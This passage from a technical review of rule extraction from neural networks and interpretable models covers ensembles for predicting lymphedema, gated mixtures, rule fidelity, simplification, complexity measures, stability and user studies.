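| Spam | 99.0 / 98.8 | 94.6 / 94.6 | 288.7 / 90.3 | 2.5 / 5.5 |

FidexGlo produces more rules, but they are shorter. On the first three datasets, the total number of conditions is about the same for both algorithms. On Spam, FidexGlo increases it from roughly 500 to 720. A rule with two or three conditions makes a single decision easier to understand, but reviewing the whole model means reading 289 rules instead of 90.

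The local search also helps with new cases that no rule covers. Bologna and Hayashi give the example of a physician with such a patient. Extracting all the rules again with the new patient included takes time, and the new rule set may differ so much from the old one that the physician has to learn it from scratch. Fidex can instead build a rule for this patient and leave the existing rules unchanged.

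### An ensemble for predicting lymphedema

The largest clinical application so far concerns arm lymphedema, a swelling that can follow breast cancer treatment. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) used data from three earlier studies on 4,177 women, 259 of whom (6.2%) had developed the condition after radiotherapy. They used bagging to train an ensemble of 30 DIMLPs with 79 inputs each.

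In ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the ensemble had a mean AUC of 0.832, against 0.824 for random forests. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. The ensemble's predicted risks were also closer to the observed frequencies. The AUC advantage is small, so it mainly shows that choosing an ensemble that yields rules did not reduce accuracy.

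FidexGlo extracted 207 rules with an average of 3.5 conditions each, or about 725 conditions in total. The 30 networks contain 29,400 weights and biases, if every unit has a bias. The rules are much simpler than the networks, but there are still too many to take in at once.

To classify a patient from the rules alone, Umbrico and colleagues add up the confidence values of the matching rules for each class and choose the class with the larger total. This makes the rule set a combination of small interpretable models, and the difference between component and global rules appears again. Suppose a new patient matches two high-risk rules with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 and two low-risk rules with confidences of 0.95 and 0.9. The totals are 1.5 and 1.85, so the patient is classified as low risk although two of the rules predict high risk. An explanation should then show all four rules and their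 confidences.

In an analysis of 3,670 of the patients, this procedure placed 1,044 in the positive class. Since only 259 women in the whole dataset had lymphedema, at least 75% of these positive results were false. This may be acceptable if the purpose is to select patients for closer monitoring, but a rule that ends in "positive" doesn't mean that the patient will probably develop lymphedema. These patients' data were also used to develop the model, so the result doesn't show how well the rules work for other patients.

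Many rules can match one patient, so Umbrico and colleagues summarise them by clinical factor. They group the 79 inputs into 29 factors, such as body mass index (BMI) and surgery. A factor's score in a rule is the share of the rule's conditions that involve the factor, multiplied by the rule's share of the total coverage of all matching rules. They multiply this score by 100 and by the share of matching rules that contain the factor, and keep each factor's highest result across the rules.

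For example, suppose a patient matches a rule with three conditions that covers 300 cases and a rule with two conditions that covers 100. BMI appears once in each rule and surgery once in the second. BMI's best score is 1/3 × 0.75 × 100 × 1 = 25, and surgery's score is 1/2 × 0.25 × 100 × 0.5 = 6.25. A final sigmoid turns both scores into values above 0.998, which almost erases the difference. With so few matching rules, the raw scores are more informative. Umbrico and colleagues point out that even the raw scores measure only how prominent a factor is in the rules. A high score doesn't mean that the factor causes lymphedema or that changing it would change the predicted class.

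### Gated mixtures of interpretable models

An ensemble uses all its modules for every case, so its component rules can't explain its decisions. Gated mixtures try to assign each case to one module. A simple form of this idea exists for DIMLPs. According to *A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks, Random Forests*, Sendi and colleagues trained diverse DIMLPs, extracted rules from each network separately and, for each case, chose the rule with the highest confidence. The chosen rule explains the decision exactly if it also determines the class, but if the ensemble's vote determines the class, the rule can be as misleading as B's rule in the example.

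Ismail, Arik, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, train an assignment module and a set of experts together. The assignment module sends each case to one expert, which can be a simple linear model. The expert's formula shows exactly how it computed the prediction. The assignment module may be interpretable or an ordinary neural network. If it is a neural network, a user can see how the expert reached its prediction, but not why the case went to that expert.

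Ghosh, Yu, Arabshahi and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, start from a trained black box instead. They train an interpretable model to handle some of the cases and explain them with logical rules about human-understandable concepts. A residual network handles the rest, and the procedure repeats on this network until the interpretable models cover the desired share of cases. Any case that still goes to the residual network has no rule, which makes the limit of the explanation explicit.

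Two of the 2026 models for oblique rules have a similar structure. REALM usually blends the linear models of several regimes, so it corresponds to a soft gate. In the regression trees of Panda and colleagues, the blend of leaves gradually shrinks to a single leaf during training, which produces a hard gate made of oblique tests. The formulas can adapt to this gradual change, whereas hardening a soft gate after training changes some decisions, such as the one at x₃ = 0.1.

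A gate is the natural choice if the cases fall into recognisable groups that need different rules, such as patients before and after surgery. It is less suitable if each module receives only part of the evidence about every case. A gate that chose between the blood tests and the patient's history would ignore one of them each time, while a weighted sum could use both, with the global rules explaining the result.

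## Simplifying and checking the rules

Rules extracted from a single network or an ensemble need to be checked before anyone relies on them. The first check is fidelity, because there is little point in shortening or interpreting rules that don't match the network. Rules that pass this check can then be simplified, measured for complexity, refitted on other data and tested with users.

### Fidelity on new cases

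The DIMLP's 100% fidelity holds only for the training set, because the extraction algorithm checks its changes only against those cases. The fidelity that matters is measured on cases used in neither training nor extraction.

In Bologna and Hayashi's 2017 paper, the most accurate rule set for thyroid data had a fidelity of 99.64% on 3,428 test cases, meaning it disagreed with the network on about 12. For distinguishing the handwritten digits 5 and 8, average fidelity was 98.8% for 262 rules from bagged networks and 96.4% for 879 rules from deep networks. A large drop in fidelity from training to test cases suggests that the rules match the network's boundary only near the training cases.

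For the bagged networks, the rules contradicted the network on an average of 21.8 of the 1,866 test digits, and another 13.1 matched no rule, so about 1.9% had no valid explanation. (The paper gives 2.2% because it miscalculates 21.8 as 28.1.) For the deep networks, the share was 7.0%.

Even perfect agreement on a small test set is weak evidence that the rules match the network. If the two agree on all 200 new cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Measuring fidelity doesn't require the true classes, though, so unlabelled cases can be added to the test set.

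### When fidelity, accuracy and coverage differ

Suppose that a network and its rules classify 200 new patients into two classes, and that no rule applies to 40 of them:

| | Rules right | Rules wrong | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 130 | 6 | 24 |
| Network wrong | 2 | 22 | 16 |

The network is right on 160 patients, so its accuracy is 80%. Coverage happens to be 80% as well. With two classes, rules and network agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is true of 152 of the 160 covered patients. The remaining figures depend on what happens to the 40 uncovered patients:

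| Treatment of uncovered patients | Fidelity | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% | 82.5% |
| Give them the network's class | 96% | 78% |
| Count them as failures | 76% | 66% |

Leaving out uncovered cases makes the rules look more accurate than the network because those cases are harder. The network is right on 85% of the covered patients but only 60% of the others. Bologna and Hayashi assign uncovered cases the class the network predicts. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, Vilone and Longo (2021) divide by all cases, so an uncovered case lowers both measures.

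Vilone and Longo compared five extraction methods on networks trained on 15 public datasets. On bank marketing data, the pedagogical method REFNE produced nine rules that covered 1% of the cases. Their fidelity was 1% by the study's formula but 100% on the cases they covered.

A rule set can also have high fidelity without distinguishing between the classes. On data about credit card clients in Taiwan, three of the methods reached 92.5% fidelity with one to three rules. Two of these rule sets were right on 77.87% of the cases, which is almost exactly the share of clients who didn't default. They probably predict "no default" for everyone, which usually matches the network's prediction because the network rarely predicts default. Calculating fidelity separately for each class would reveal the problem, because fidelity would be close to zero for the clients the network predicts will default.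 One of the two rule sets also scored 100% for robustness, which Vilone and Longo measure by adding small random changes to the inputs, but any rule set that always predicts the same class would get that score.

Rules can also be faithful to a network that predicts poorly. On a task of predicting from brain signals whether a person's eyes are open, the C4.5Rule-PANE method produced 2,768 rules with full coverage and 82% fidelity, but only 53% accuracy. The network's accuracy on validation data was 55%, hardly better than guessing. In such a case, the network needs improving before the rules do.

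Vilone and Longo found too little evidence across their eight measures to call any method superior. That is a good reason to report the measures side by side instead of adding them into one score.

### Simplifying in small steps

Simplification should start with the safest step, deleting redundant rules and conditions. Small coefficients can then be set to zero, and the others rounded last. Each step should be followed by a count of the held-out cases that the rules and the network classify differently. The comparison should always be with the original network, because many small changes can add up. A sudden rise in the count means the last step went too far.

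Take the condition 2.03x₁ + 0.97x₂ + 0.11x₃ > 0, and suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Simplified condition | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| 2.03x₁ + 0.97x₂ > 0 | 1.6% |
| 2x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 1.7% |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 10.9% |
| x₁ > 0 | 14.3% |

Here the simplification should stop at 2x₁ + x₂ > 0. The percentages come from the correlation ρ between the old weighted sum and the new one. If w and v are the lists of old and new coefficients and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, then

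ρ = w′Σv / √(w′Σw · v′Σv).

For normally distributed inputs and thresholds at the mean, the share of changed decisions is arccos(ρ)/π. Even at a correlation of ρ = 0.99, 4.5% of the decisions change.

Real inputs are rarely normally distributed, so the count on held-out cases is still necessary, but most cases can't change class. If x₃ stays between −3 and 3, deleting 0.11x₃ changes the sum by at most 0.33, so only cases whose sum lies within 0.33 of the threshold can switch class.

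Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, use the same correlation and a similar bound for a classifier that multiplies powers of the inputs:

z = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … · xₘ^βₘ.

As with body mass index, a threshold on z is an oblique condition on the logarithms of the inputs and generally a curved one on the inputs themselves. This model has several simplified versions. The pruned version keeps only the inputs with the largest exponents. The signs-only version also replaces each remaining exponent with 1 or −1. The scorecard replaces each remaining input with a yes-or-no test at its median and assigns that test one to five points.

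The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is 1 if the model ranks every positive case above every negative one, and it is about equal to the share of positive cases if the ranking is random.

| Dataset | Share of positives | Full | Pruned | Signs only | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 |
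| Credit card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 |

Pruning had almost no effect on performance, although it reduced the loan model from 42 inputs to about six. Removing the sizes of the exponents was harmless on two datasets but hurt performance badly on the loan data. Turning measurements into yes-or-no tests hurt performance the most, but Lumadjeng and colleagues deliberately fixed the cut-offs at the medians, and a scorecard with fitted cut-offs would probably do better.

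Pruning can change a model's behaviour even when it barely changes its performance. To measure fidelity, Lumadjeng and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two models rank all pairs of cases in the same order and −1 if they always rank them in opposite orders. On the card fraud data, pruning lowered the performance by only 0.002, but τ between the full and pruned models was 0.70. If there are few ties, about 15% of the pairs changed order.

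For the signs-only version, the formula τ = (2/π) arcsin(ρ) can predict this agreement before anyone builds the simpler rule. The prediction was off by 0.017 on average for three of the datasets, but by 0.236 on the account fraud data, where many cases tie because the main inputs are counts with few distinct values.

Calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies, is a weak check on its own. After recalibration, the card fraud scorecard's calibration error rounded to zero, although the scorecard could barely rank transactions by risk. Only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, so predicting a 0.17% risk for every transaction would be equally well calibrated.

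### Approximate covering

In an IMLP, simplification can begin when the extractor turns activation patterns into rules. Bologna made the IMLP's rules easier to understand, with a small loss of accuracy, by using approximate covering, which allows some disagreements with the table of patterns. One way to do this is to weight each pattern by its number of training cases and limit the total number of disagreements. In the following table, a dash means that the condition doesn't matter.

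| Pressure above 140 | Age above 60 | Cholesterol above 240 | Network's class | Training patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | high risk | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | high risk | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | low risk | 37 |
| 0 | – | – | low risk | 60 |

An exact covering needs four rules with seven conditions:

- if pressure is above 140 and age is above 60, then high risk;
- if pressure is above 140 and cholesterol is above 240, then high risk;
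- if pressure is at most 140, then low risk;
- if age is at most 60 and cholesterol is at most 240, then low risk.

If the minimiser may disagree with the network on up to three patients, it can drop cholesterol altogether. Three rules with four conditions remain:

- if pressure is above 140 and age is above 60, then high risk;
- if pressure is at most 140, then low risk;
- if age is at most 60, then low risk.

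Fidelity on the training set is now 98.5%. If the network learned the deleted pattern from three accidental cases, the shorter rules may even be more accurate on new patients. But if the pattern is real, the rules miss younger patients with high pressure and high cholesterol. Someone should look at each case where the rules and the network disagree. If these cases all belong to one recognisable group, the approximation has probably removed something important.

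Simplifying the network before extraction involves a similar trade-off. Bologna and Hayashi trained deep DIMLPs on only 1,000 of the 11,272 training digits and stopped the final training after three passes. The number of rules fell by a factor of 13, and their accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

Bergamin, Confalonieri and Aiolli (2025), in *(Sometimes) Less is More*, instead penalised the number of active weights in a network of logical operations. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. On census income data, the total rule length fell from 485 to 273 and F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.781. On letter recognition, the length fell from 7,335 to 1,779, but F1 also fell, from 0.810 to 0.655. The penalty strength that helped on the census data was much too high for letter recognition.

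### Measuring complexity fairly

Counting rules favours complex shapes, because one quadric condition can replace many simpler ones. A fair comparison also includes the number of conditions, the inputs per condition and the free constants. Suppose that three rule sets describe the same class equally well in data with four inputs:

| Rule set | Rules | Conditions | Inputs per condition | Free constants |
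|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-parallel | 6 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Oblique | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| General quadric | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The quadric set has the fewest rules and conditions, the axis-parallel set has the fewest inputs per condition, and the oblique set has the fewest constants. If several conditions use the same weighted sum, as in the heart disease rules, its coefficients should count only once.

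File size can measure rules of any shape with a single number. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists it as a generally applicable measure of explanation size. However, changing "x₁" to "resting blood pressure" makes the file larger even though it makes the rule easier to read.

Freitas objects to using model size as the only measure of comprehensibility. His alternative, "prediction-explanation size", is the average number of conditions used to explain each prediction. Suppose that a rule with one condition covers 90% of the cases, and two rules with ten conditions each cover the rest without overlapping. The average is seven conditions per rule but 1.9 per prediction. A long rule for rare exceptions therefore adds much less to this measure than to a count of all the conditions in the model.

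*Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* proposes a related measure for decision trees called explanation size, based on the set of inputs needed to explain a classification. Applied to rules, this measure would give the quadric condition in the table a size of four, although it is one condition.

A default class can distort these counts. To compare their thyroid rules with published ones, Bologna and Hayashi replaced all the rules for the largest class, normal thyroid function, with a default. Their most accurate set then had four rules with 19 conditions in total and a default with none, an average of 3.8 conditions per rule if the default is counted as a rule. But 92.6% of the people in the data are normal, so most predictions come from the default. To justify one of these predictions, a reader has to show that none of the four rules applies.

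All four rules in this example require the 17th input to exceed 0.0061 or a higher threshold, so the missing explanation can be a valid rule with one condition, "if the 17th input is at most 0.0061, then normal". Including it would add one rule but make many predictions easier to explain.

The shape of a model therefore doesn't determine how readable it is. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) similarly suggests that a very simple support vector machine may be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree.

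### Stability under resampling

Accurate, short rules can still depend on which cases happened to be in the training set. One test is to draw perhaps 20 random samples from the training data with replacement, repeat both training and extraction on each, and compare the 20 rule sets and the classes they give to the same held-out cases. If the classes vary a lot, the model is unreliable. If the classes agree but the rules differ, each rule set is only one of several possible descriptions, so there is little reason to interpret its exact thresholds and coefficients.

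Rules often vary more than the networks they come from. In repeated runs on the digits 5 and 8, the accuracy of Bologna and Hayashi's deep networks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, while the number of rules averaged 879 with a standard deviation of 243. Bergamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a stable rule set, and point to earlier work that combines several independent runs. For the mushroom data, they print two sets of seven rules, one from training with their penalty and one from training without it. Both methods had a perfect average F1 score, but the two sets share only three rules.

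The harm from simplification can also vary between data splits. On the loan data, the agreement between the signs-only version and the full model averaged τ = 0.57 over five random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A simplification that is harmless for one fitted model may therefore damage the next, so the changed decisions have to be counted again after every refit.

Coefficients are especially unstable if inputs are correlated. Suppose that x₂ is almost exactly 2x₁. These three conditions then give the same class in nearly every case:

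- x₁ > 1;
- x₁ + x₂ > 3;
- 2x₂ − 3x₁ > 1.

Substituting 2x₁ for x₂ turns each condition into x₁ > 1. Yet x₂ seems irrelevant in the first condition and as important as x₁ in the second, and in the third a high x₁ seems to count against the class. Single coefficients are therefore a poor measure of importance. Changing the inputs together is more informative. If x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.2, the left-hand side of every condition rises by 10% of its threshold.

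The three conditions differ when x₂ = 2x₁ no longer holds. For x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 1, only x₁ > 1 is true. If x₂ = 2x₁ + e, where e is a small deviation, the conditions become x₁ > 1, x₁ + e/3 > 1 and x₁ + 2e > 1. The third condition, which has large coefficients of opposite sign, is six times as sensitive to the deviation as x₁ + x₂ > 3, so such coefficients on correlated inputs are a warning sign.

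Deleting a correlated input also requires refitting the rule. Removing x₂ from x₁ + x₂ > 3 leaves x₁ > 3, which misclassifies every case with x₁ between 1 and 3. After refitting, the threshold should be close to 1.

Vilone and Longo avoid the problem by removing inputs before training until no pair has a rank correlation above 0.66 in absolute value. This makes coefficients easier to interpret, but it can discard useful information. In one of Lumadjeng and colleagues' loan models, total interest received has an exponent of 1.92 and total payment has an exponent of −1.77. Payments include interest, so the two amounts probably rise together, and the model depends roughly on the share of payments that was interest. If either input were removed, the model could no longer use that share. Adding the ratio as an input would keep the information and give the reader one number to interpret.

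### Tests with users

Few studies have tested whether people can use rules with weighted or curved conditions. In the most recent, Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 respondents four versions of a loan classifier and a fraud classifier: the pruned product of powers, the signs-only rule, the scorecard and a tally that gives every condition one point. Respondents rated how easy each version was to understand and chose the one they would use in practice, without knowing how accurate each was.

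For every version, 92% to 100% of the answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Respondents found the three simplified versions easier than the product. Their preferences depended on their profession:

| Preferred version | Finance and risk professionals (14) | AI researchers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs-only rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned product | 14% | 10% |

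Two respondents belonged to neither group. Each person chose once per classifier, so the 57% is 16 of 28 choices. Lumadjeng and colleagues call the study exploratory and note that it measures stated preferences rather than actual decisions.

The wording of the signs-only rule may also have helped it. Respondents read a sentence such as "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low", with similar conditions added. The classifier multiplies and divides the measurements and compares the result with a threshold that the sentence doesn't mention. The sentence is easy to read, but nobody could use it to work out the classifier's decision for a borderline applicant.

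Such tests could resemble the survey in *Editable XAI* (2026), where participants learn to read a rule about age and then judge which of several statements are true, for instance whether a 40-year-old counts as old. These questions check whether someone can apply a rule, which ratings of how easy the rule is to understand can't do. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares users' understanding of different explanation techniques, and is also relevant because oblique conditions put weights inside a rule.

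Of these studies, only the 2011 paper *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* is known to have tested oblique rules. None is known to have tested quadric conditions. The closest is the pruned product, which has a curved boundary. Respondents found it the hardest version to understand. Without such tests, designers have to rely on their own judgement. For example, Vilone and Longo report that REFNE limits each rule to three conditions because its designers considered longer rules unintelligible.

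With so little evidence, anyone who plans to use oblique or quadric rules should test them on the intended readers. One simple test is to give a few specialists the rules and ten cases, ask them to classify each case, and record their errors and the time taken. Some cases should come in pairs in which one input rises and another falls, because these changes are the hardest to judge by eye in a weighted sum or tilted ellipsoid. If the specialists know which way each input moves the result but still get these pairs wrong, they need a calculator or chart alongside the rule, or a simpler rule.
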